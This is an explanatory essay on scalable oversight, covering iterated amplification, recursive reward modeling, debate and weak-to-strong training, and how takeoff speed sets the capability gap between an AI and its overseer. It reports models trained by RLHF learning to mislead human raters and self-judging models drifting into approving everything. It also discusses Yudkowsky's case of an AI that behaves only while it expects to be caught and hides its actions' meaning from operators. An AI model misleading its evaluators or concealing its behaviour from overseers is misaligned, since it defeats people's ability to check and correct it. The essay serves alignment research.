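# Scalable Oversight and the Size of the Capability Gap: What Amplification, Debate and Weak-to-Strong Training Assume about AI Takeoff

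## What does a chain of overseers assume about the gap at each step?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to judge or train an AI system on work that its overseer could not judge unaided. The overseer, which supplies the training signal or the final verdict, may be a person, another model, or people and models working together. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Several of the best-known proposals work as a chain in which people oversee a first system, that system helps them oversee a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Whether the chain works depends on how much more capable each new system is than its overseer, and on how long anyone has to check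 it. AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, could widen that gap or shorten the time for checking.

### Why human feedback stops working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core method for steering language models, trains a model to produce more of the kind of output that people rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that produces a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model has described it honestly or whether it is safe to run. Training still requires a rating, so the rater guesses, and the model learns to produce whatever makes people guess favourably.

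Evidence for that last step comes from models much weaker than today's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 9.4% on a question-answering task and by 14.3% on a programming task, while correctness barely changed. On the programming task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A model that learned from a reward without the same imperfections misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

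Geoffrey Irving, cofounder and chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, described a similar effect in Go in an 80,000 Hours interview published in August 2026. A Go program that trains only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A human rater is like that opponent because the rater's strength is also fixed.

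*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can't do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge another's attempt. Waiting for the outcome is a poor substitute for that judgment. Several years of growth figures might eventually show whether an economic policy was good, but a model that gets feedback only once every few years will learn very slowly.

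### The chain as an induction

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which agents help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. People first train an agent A₁ by rating its work directly. At each later step k, they train agent Aₖ, and the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps them evaluate what Aₖ does. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and people use this information to rate the novel. Each helper has an easier job than the novelist, so people can train the helpers first.

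The paper compares the case for trusting the last agent to a proof by induction. Mathematicians use induction to prove something about every natural number: they show that it holds for the first number, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. For an oversight chain, call the successive systems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. The argument then runs like this:

- **Base case:** people can oversee S₁ well enough to make it trustworthy.
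- **Step:** if Sₖ is trustworthy, and Sₖ₊₁ is more capable than its overseer by no more than some amount *g*, then Sₖ (with whatever people and tools work alongside it) can make Sₖ₊₁ trustworthy too.

If both hold, people can trust the last system however long the chain is. Each use of the step is one stage of the chain. Mathematical induction has no clause like the one about *g*, because whole numbers, unlike AI systems, come at fixed intervals.

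Good behaviour by current models is mostly evidence about the base case. Irving gives it only a little weight beyond that, because those models are still less capable than people in many ways.

The step requires Sₖ to judge the work of Sₖ₊₁ correctly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its verdicts can serve as feedback that improves the stronger one. But Sₖ₊₁ must also come out of its training fit to be the next overseer, and good marks don't guarantee that. A system may behave well on every task because it has never had anything to gain by behaving badly, or because it has worked out what its overseer checks. Both reasons may stop applying once it has to judge Sₖ₊₂. So a "trustworthy" system must not only do good work but also judge the next system honestly and make sure that system will do the same in its turn. This is hard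 to test for, because most of the behavior in question happens several stages later.

The inductive argument for trusting a chain of overseers holds only if something keeps errors bounded, because errors can build up even when no system intends harm. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this risk in models that judge their own outputs. The part that answers and the part that judges may adapt to the same errors, which can accumulate until the judge marks every answer correct. A training method called SPELL limits this drift by checking the judge against questions whose answers a fixed rule can verify, which helps where such questions exist. The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether developers could find a way to make them shrink, for instance by training agents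 to look for them.

Irving expects that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this idea, in which models supervise themselves as they get stronger, alongside character training and a lot of monitoring. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

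### A chain that would work in the wrong order

Irving gave 80,000 Hours a thought experiment in which a perfect superintelligent model already exists and can go back in time to supervise its own training, from weak model to strong. He said that would go fine, possibly with exactly the algorithms that labs use today. But nobody has trained the perfect model yet, so slightly weaker models, or earlier versions of the same model, have to guide the later ones. Irving said "we just don't know" whether that works.

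The imaginary overseer is more capable than the system it oversees, so judging that system is easy, and it is assumed to be trustworthy, so the trust it passes on is not in doubt. The induction step requires both the ability to judge and trustworthiness. A real chain has to meet both requirements with an overseer that is weaker than its trainee and whose own trustworthiness depends on the previous stage.

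### Jumps, speed and height

The capability gap at a stage is how much more capable the supervised system is than its overseer, counting the overseer's helpers and tools as part of the overseer. Researchers have no agreed unit for it. Burns and colleagues compare models by the computing power used to pretrain them, while one framework summarised in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) uses Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens, especially when the AI works at machine scale and speed. The cycle time is the calendar time from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

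People use "fast takeoff" to mean several things that affect a chain of overseers differently. Some mean that a new system is far more capable than the one before it, which widens the gap at that step. Some mean that new systems arrive only weeks apart, which leaves less time for checking but need not widen any gap. Others mean that AI ends up far above human level, which by itself adds steps to the chain and so creates more chances for an error to go undetected.

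Leo Gao, who worked on weak-to-strong generalization with Burns and colleagues, wrote a post called *takes on takeoff* that lists reasons to care about discontinuities. One is that techniques in which systems supervise slightly smarter systems, such as recursive reward modeling (RRM), depend on there not being a big jump in capabilities. Other reasons concern time, since there may be little or none between a warning shot and catastrophe. Gao's main concern is that alignment techniques that work before a discontinuity may stop working after it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also separates speed from continuity. Developers will probably use each generation of models to help align the next, and the post argues that continuity makes this more likely to succeed even when takeoff is fairly fast.

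Even if progress is smooth, the gap between one model and the next can be large, because it also depends on how often developers train a new model. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every eight months. Together these give 3.5 doublings a year of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Suppose that progress follows this curve smoothly and that each model oversees the next one unaided. A developer that trains a new model every six months then increases effective compute about 3.4 times at each step, while one that waits two years increases it 128 times in a single step.

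Now suppose that AI-run research makes everything go four times as fast. At both speeds, the table shows effective compute doubling 21 times, an increase of about two million times.

| Pace of progress | New model every | Effective compute relative to overseer | Stages | Whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 doublings a year | 6 months | 3.4 times | 12 | 6 years |
| 3.5 doublings a year | 2 years | 128 times | 3 | 6 years |
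| 14 doublings a year | 6 months | 128 times | 3 | 18 months |
| 14 doublings a year | 1.5 months | 3.4 times | 12 | 18 months |

The final level is the same in every row. The speed of the climb doesn't by itself determine the size of the gaps, but the faster developer can't keep both its old step size and its old schedule.

If progress runs at a rate *r* and each cycle takes time *T*, the gap is *r* × *T*. An overseer that can handle a gap of at most *g* therefore needs *T* to be no longer than *g*/*r*. *T* must also be at least *R*, the time people need to check each stage properly. Both conditions can hold only if *r* × *R* is no greater than *g*. If a proper check takes three months, for example, the smallest gap the developer can achieve is about 0.9 doublings at the slower pace and 3.5 doublings at the faster one. When progress is faster than *g*/*R*, the developer has to accept larger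 steps or hastier checks.

Real cases are messier than the table because compute is only an input, and Gao points out that a continuous change in inputs can produce a sudden jump in some result that people care about. A 3.4-fold step in compute might be trivial for one skill and enormous for another.

An overseer's ability also depends on how much time it has. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case for oversight research is a person who could understand any one action of an AI after enough investigation, but can't investigate every action that thoroughly. A reviewer might find the security hole in a software change after a week's work and miss it in ten minutes. The post distinguishes low throughput, where the budget covers too few verdicts, from high latency, where the verdicts arrive too late. Shortening the cycle without adding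 staff makes both worse. In practice this weakens the overseer, so the gap grows even though the new model is no stronger than planned.

Shah and colleagues base their plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, research effort and data. They do not assume a limit on how much progress can happen in a given period, because automated research could increase those inputs much faster than people do now. If they are right, a developer that raises the inputs gradually can expect moderate gaps between successive models. The assumption does not rule out a large gap when a developer raises the inputs a hundredfold between one model and the next, and it gives human reviewers no extra time.

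### Where each scheme needs the gap to be small

Iterated amplification trains a model to match a person working with several copies of it. It needs small steps from one model to the next because Christiano and colleagues expect that team to be only "modestly smarter" than the model alone, and a jump in capability could wipe out the team's lead. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The method needs a small gap between the debaters, but in theory the judge can be far behind them as long as one debater can find the flaw in the other's case. Weak-to-strong training teaches a strong model from a weaker model's labels. It sets no limit on the gap in advance, but it needs a small one on some tasks, such as the chess puzzles on which Burns and colleagues saw the benefit shrink as the gap between the strong model and its supervisor grew.

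## How does iterated amplification keep the overseer ahead?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, designed the method to keep the overseer stronger than the model it trains in every round. The overseer is a team of one person and many copies of that model. If this works, the capability gap is negative at each stage, and the developer can choose how far ahead the overseer is.

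### The loop

In 2016 Christiano defined capability amplification as a transformation that turns a weak policy (a rule for what to do or say in response to each input) into a better one, typically by applying the weak policy many times and using more computation. His example was a question-answering system that can't say whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask the system how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then work out from its answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

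The team is much slower than the system alone. Distillation recovers the speed by training a model to give, in one step, the answer that the team reached in many. Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the model X and the team Amplify(X). A round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H asks several more, then writes an answer to the original question.
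3. The developers collect many such answers and train X to predict them.
4. The improved X replaces the old copies, so H has better helpers and the team is stronger than before.

At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X first learns to answer the questions that H can solve unaided. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. Asking a person every time would cost too much, so the developers also train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. That model produces the training data for X, and H keeps giving it new examples because X's answers change as X learns.

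DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through a similar loop. Its neural network suggested moves, a search that consulted the network thousands of times found better ones, and the network then learned to predict the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who wins, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. The only standard for a good answer is implicit in what H asks and how H combines the replies, so if H does this badly, X learns to do it badly too.

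### Humans consulting humans

Christiano described the ideal limit of the loop in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it.

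The definition may not determine a single behaviour. If every Hugh passes the question on, nobody works on it. A reader pointed out that the definition would also allow an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that several solutions can exist when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

Actual training approximates a finite tree. Suppose H spends an hour on each question and asks ten subquestions, and the first model, X₀, has learned to imitate H working alone. If each distillation is perfect, four rounds go as follows.

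| Round | Team | Hours of human thought the answer represents | Leaves of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and ten calls to X₀ | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | H and ten calls to X₁ | 111 | 100 |
| 3 | H and ten calls to X₂ | 1,111 | 1,000 |
| 4 | H and ten calls to X₃ | 11,111 | 10,000 |

The model trained in the fourth round, X₄, reproduces in one pass the answer of a tree with 10,000 people at the bottom. At 2,000 working hours a year, the whole tree represents about five and a half years of thought. Nobody has to assemble the tree, because a training example in any round takes one hour of H's time and ten calls to the latest model.

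X₄ doesn't have to retrace the tree, either. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to find its own ways of answering, including shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. That makes it much more efficient, but an overseer can't check X₄'s answer by reading 10,000 intermediate steps, because X₄ may never have taken them.

### A lead that the developer chooses

Giving H more copies of X, or more time with them, should widen the team's lead over X. Christiano and colleagues argue that X can learn from even a small lead, such as ten copies together doing only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work, and they have no office politics or conflicting incentives. Human organisations have all of these problems and still often outperform individuals.

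However, a lead is only useful if the model can learn from it. When AlphaGo Zero stopped improving, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The amplified player was still more than 2,000 points ahead, but the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's results.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles:

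- say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same reshuffling of 64 items
- find the value of a variable defined through a series of 64 assignments
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards
- find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
- find the root of the tree that contains a given point

A hand-written program replaced the human. To find where an item ended up after 32 reshuffles, for example, the program queried X for the item's position after 16, then queried X again for where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more. The program could look up the effect of a single reshuffle directly. X was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the difficulty increased each time X could predict at least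 85% of the team's answers.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, although nobody gave X the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but far fewer examples. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, to learn how to split problems.

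On the reshuffling puzzle, the task examined most closely, X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, so the overseer stayed ahead. The team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X to get one of its own right.

These results show that the loop can be stable when a good way of splitting the problem already exists. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results are not evidence that people can split up economic policy or network security, because the program came with the right method for every puzzle. X also learned purely by imitation, which may not be how developers would use the scheme.

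### How the lead can disappear

Christiano and colleagues suspected that, for many important uses, the team would score X's outputs and X would learn by reinforcement to earn high scores. An imitator usually falls a little short of what it imitates, as X did in the puzzles, but a system trained for high scores isn't limited in this way. It may produce answers that the team would never have written and can't properly judge, leaving the overseer behind again, as in ordinary RLHF.

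Developers have a reason to take that risk. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano guessed that a version built on reinforcement learning could probably be as capable as the underlying learning algorithm allowed, while a version built on prediction probably could not. Distillation by prediction best protects the overseer's lead, but it is also likely to produce the weaker model.

Errors can eat into the lead as well. If H needs all ten subanswers to be right, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, H has everything needed only about 90% of the time. X then learns from the resulting mistakes, unless H notices them, and brings them to the next round as a helper. (How such errors add up over a long chain is a question for later.)

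A model can inherit traits as well as wrong answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstition about luck or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every new model started afresh from the original model and learned by imitation, the traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait grew markedly in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. The luck trait grew in some runs with 24 starting examples but fell almost to zero with 26.

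With preference training, by contrast, traits could grow reliably from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme. Roe and colleagues started each new model from its predecessor's weights and trained it to favour the predecessor's answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time.

This result is encouraging for distillation by imitation from a fresh start, but less so for a model that developers keep updating with rewards. The experiment involved no human and no subquestions, so it tested only copying, not what the amplified team might add. A trait that only persists is still a problem if it is harmful and nobody noticed it in the first round.

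The overseer might also keep its lead over its own trainee while both fall behind someone else's model. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, considers this under the heading "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors. People, even with AI assistants, learn by weighing arguments and running experiments, and there is no particular reason to expect the two methods to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. The report compares a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with a model that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The explanatory model might cost far more to train.

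If that is generally true, a competitor who trains directly for results could get a model that knows things no amplified team could work out on the same budget. A team overseeing that model would face the usual large gap. Amplification can therefore keep the gap small only for models trained in the loop, and developers will keep using the loop only if it doesn't put them at too great a disadvantage.

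### Do trustworthy pieces make a trustworthy whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the best-known criticisms in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), published with Christiano's replies. He argued that even if every copy of X is well-meaning, the team may not be. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols to produce sensible replies in Chinese. The man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, thousands of decent people each carrying out a tiny part of a calculation can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands it.

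Christiano agreed that good parts can add up to a bad whole, but he argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a powerful search for whatever will win the approval of the people inside the system. He wanted to start with weak agents that do none of this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. This answers the claim, based on the Chinese room, that the scheme *must* fail. But combining the agents safely is still hard, because somebody has to be able to tell whether a new arrangement of harmless agents contains a harmful search.

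Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about imitation. A perfect copy of a good person would do only what that person would do, whereas a system trained to maximize a score may also do other things. His example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, which a test of its cube-solving would not detect.

Imitating a person exactly, however, is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a human perfectly would probably have to be smarter than any human, so the developers would need a dangerously capable system before they could start the first round. The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but 5 IQ points duller would be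 fairly safe. A copy that had only passed every test a human examiner could devise might differ from him in any way the examiner couldn't detect.

Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and said that his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped for copies whose flaws would make them less competent without making them harmful. To get them, he proposed informed oversight, in which the amplified team, which is smarter than X, also gets some insight into X's internal workings and uses it to look for hidden side effects. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which X would behave worst before X encountered them. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team provides answers for X to imitate and also inspects X from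 time to time during training.

The team's lead therefore matters even more than the basic loop suggests, because the team needs it both to produce answers worth learning and to catch a trainee that has learned something else. If X becomes more capable than the team, the team fails at both.

The two also discussed an earlier idea for dealing with untrustworthy imitators, which was to train a million of them and look for disagreements. Christiano had become pessimistic about it by then. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a scheme only ten times slower than its competitors was "almost totally doomed".

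### Can people think hard thoughts in short pieces?

Yudkowsky's other main challenge concerned agents that each run for a single day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives, when none would run long enough to learn the necessary calculus. The only way he could see was for the agents to follow a program that none of them understood, which is the Chinese room again.

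Christiano had posed much the same problem in 2016, imagining people who had never learned calculus and had one day each to work on understanding a general relativity textbook. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies, none of whom understood the theory, which he said sounded hard. He called a dividing line between weaker and stronger policies that amplification can't cross an *obstruction*. At such a line the team's lead no longer helps, and further rounds of amplification won't change that.

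We can only guess how much a tree could do. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader proposed a tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for a day and asks ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could pass each other references to larger bodies of work. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

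A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that the working time given to each copy was decisive. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could match one scientist with a year, because each could spend a day or two absorbing what the others had found and still have time to add to it. Scientists with ten minutes each would never get that far, however many there were. If this is right, letting each copy think for longer should help, but each training example would then take longer to produce. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano had settled on a day because developers couldn't collect enough examples that took a month each.

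In reply, Christiano argued that people can divide up knowledge as well as labour. One person might handle one constraint on a theory and somebody else another, with nobody holding the whole theory in mind. Flashes of insight are harder to divide, but a group could search through a huge number of ideas and divide the work of checking them. The checking would have to be very secure, since a search that large might turn up an idea that exploits a weakness in the checkers. The scheme then doesn't have to assume that every invention can be broken into pieces, only that the work of judging it can.

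Christiano hoped to settle the disagreement by experiment, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years that people could break up tasks like Yudkowsky's. Asked two years later, he said that these had not appeared and that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. Some later work has looked for other ways to divide the overseer's job. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that no single expert can verify from end to end, and uses judgments that only rule an answer out. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

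## How did the case for gradual takeoff develop alongside iterated amplification?

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that AI will arrive gradually, and his amplification scheme needs small steps between models. He worked on both ideas over the same years and they fit together well, but he argued for them on separate grounds, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

### Two lines of writing

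Christiano had been proposing schemes of this kind since about 2014, at first under the name "bootstrapping". In October 2016 he renamed the process capability amplification, because people used "bootstrapping" for too many other things. His post that month already described a gradual climb, which he called *reachability*. A policy C is reachable from a policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each one is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Developers must also be able to build every policy in the chain efficiently, for example as a ten-layer neural network. He aimed to reach every policy that can be built efficiently, starting from one that does nothing.

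Reachability is a condition on which systems can exist, so an obstruction breaks the chain however fast or slow progress is. In an artificial example from Christiano, a person's brain holds a random function of a string of bits, people can feed in one bit per second, and nobody can learn the function's values except by asking. If a round of amplification lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will give the value for a string of N + 1 bits. He saw this as a problem only if the function held information about how to act effectively, rather than just noise, because a system that knew the function might then outcompete one that didn't.

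Competition is as close as the 2016 post comes to the subject of takeoff. It makes no forecast of how fast AI will improve.

Christiano published the forecast on 24 February 2018 in an essay called "Takeoff speeds". In a short summary posted with it, he explained why the question mattered for strategy. He imagined plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) playing out in a world where everything was already going crazy, while people who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. The summary doesn't mention amplification. His amplification paper with Shlegeris and Amodei appeared later that year and defended small steps on the ground that a model can learn from even a small lead. That is a claim about training, and it could be true even if takeoff is fast.

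Amplification came before the case for gradual takeoff, and worries about competition appear in both. Nothing in these texts shows that Christiano adopted the forecast to support the method or designed the method around the forecast.

### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

The basic argument of "Takeoff speeds" has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy and the military balance by the time the strongest one arrives, and its advantage over everything else will be modest.

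The first premise is only that building the weaker system is possible. Competition gives a reason to expect that somebody will build it. Christiano argued that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform the world, because they would have earned six months of absurd profits. If many developers are looking for opportunities like this, they should leave few large jumps for any one of them to make.

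Christiano thought this kind of argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He pointed readers to the research group AI Impacts, which had published its own review the day before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The group knew of no compelling argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies, but it considered the question open.

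Christiano thought the best argument against gradual takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build nuclear plants, so a small change in design can apparently bring an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for scientific ability, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful, so they should find useful abilities early and improve them steadily. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* identifies this optimisation for performance as what he thought the chimp comparison was missing. He answered the argument from self-improvement similarly, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

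Christiano also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing at about 19% a year. In the fast scenario he argued against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

"Slow" is an odd word for this, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years, as AI Impacts notes. The 2020 post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a better label, "continuous, but fast". Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

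### World output and the gap between models

Christiano's test measures world economic output, which can grow slowly even when the gap between a model and its overseer is large, or quickly when the gap is small.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that world output can shoot up even when AI improves smoothly, because a steadily accelerating AI sector can be too small to affect the total until it is nearly transformative. A reply to the post disputes this with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Takeoff counts as slow in this model because the four-year doubling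 finishes before the one-year doubling starts.

The result depends on the growth rate, however. If AI output grows just as smoothly but tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. In the four years before that, AI has added only about an eighth to the total, so this growth counts as a fast takeoff. Neither calculation accounts for how many models the developers trained. They might have released a slightly better one every week, in which case each overseer would have faced a small gap.

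The economy might also barely react. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, at which output would take 14 to 18 years to double. The labs could go through dozens of stages, large or small, before Christiano's test gave any result.

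AI research itself will probably speed up before the wider economy does. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The chance is about 25% if takeoff runs from the point where AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point where it can do all of them, and about 10% if it runs from 20% to 100% of AI research and development. The research measure gives a longer takeoff because it starts sooner. People who supervise models inside a lab would notice the acceleration while economic statistics still looked ordinary.

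Conversely, an economic boom can be smooth even when there are large capability gaps between successive models. If developers train a new model only every two years, world output could double over four years while businesses find uses for just two models. That would count as a slow takeoff in economic terms, even though the overseer would twice face a model far more capable than the one before.

A slow takeoff by Christiano's test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for small capability gaps. His argument is more relevant to oversight than his test, because it implies that somebody will have built intermediate systems. But an overseer needs access to one, and if the closest intermediate system belongs to a competitor, the developer may have to rely on its own much older model.

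### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff speeds" and then argued about it with Christiano. In one of his scenarios, a group uses fairly crude language models to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over four years, which meets Christiano's test for gradual takeoff. Then someone builds real AGI and everyone dies. Yudkowsky didn't think this was likely, but he wanted to show that people can infer little about the next system from a doubling of output.

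Yudkowsky mainly objected to inferring smooth effects from smooth inputs. In a nuclear pile, neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows exponentially, even though the two piles are almost identical. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

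His most troubling example for oversight was an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It behaves because it expects them to catch it if it doesn't. A slightly more capable AI, which is sure it can hide everything, has no such reason to behave. A tiny difference in capability therefore changes behaviour completely, and the weaker system's good record is no evidence of how the stronger one will act. This is a serious problem for the induction behind an oversight chain, which assumes that small gaps are safe to cross, and it is most serious when the overseer judges only by behaviour. Christiano meant informed oversight for this sort of case, but it has to work before the model can hide from it.

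Yudkowsky also complained that the essay assumed away the problem of alignment. It describes competition in which everybody seems able to use their most powerful AI profitably, which requires the AI to do what its owner wants. If developers can't align the intermediate systems, they may hold them back, and then those systems won't transform the world in advance as forecast.

The gradual takeoff Christiano described in his replies could still be quick. He expected AI's contribution to research to be about equal to people's when it overtook them, so progress at that point would look much like progress just before it. He estimated that AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. But once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, he said, the next doubling might take only six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, the fourth doubling,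 counting from the six-month one, would take about three weeks, and the whole infinite series would fit into a year.

Progress of this kind is gradual in the sense that it passes through every level of capability. A chain with one stage per doubling would keep the same step size, but its overseers would have six months to check one model and three weeks to check the model three stages later. So even on Christiano's own account, gradual progress does far more to limit the capability gap than to preserve the time available to check each model.

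He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then became willing.

Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on a way to settle the matter. Each thought events from 2015 to 2020 had fit his view better than the other's. Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 rather than 2055. Christiano said the forecast would have been wrong if that meant something like a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all of a star's energy output), not just that things felt crazy.

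### Continuity as a premise for alignment

Other writers connected takeoff to oversight more directly than Christiano had. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Matthew Barnett (2019) wanted to drop the words "slow" and "soft". He defined a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows what people would have predicted from past progress, with no single project suddenly getting far ahead of all the others. Such a takeoff can still be fast. In 2014 one type of image generator produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018, after a series of papers that each made minor improvements, it produced nearly photorealistic ones.

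Barnett argued that the usefulness of many alignment approaches depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If one AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, its developers have to get its values right the first time. If progress is continuous, each new AI will be only slightly more capable than earlier ones, including those that monitor it, so people can deal with badly behaved systems as they appear. He expected failures to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's.

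Barnett's definition doesn't quite guarantee his conclusion, which also depends on developers training new models often and keeping their monitors up to date. A developer that trains a new model only every two years can be exactly on trend, and if its rivals do the same, no project suddenly gets far ahead. But the AIs that monitor its new model may still be two years old.

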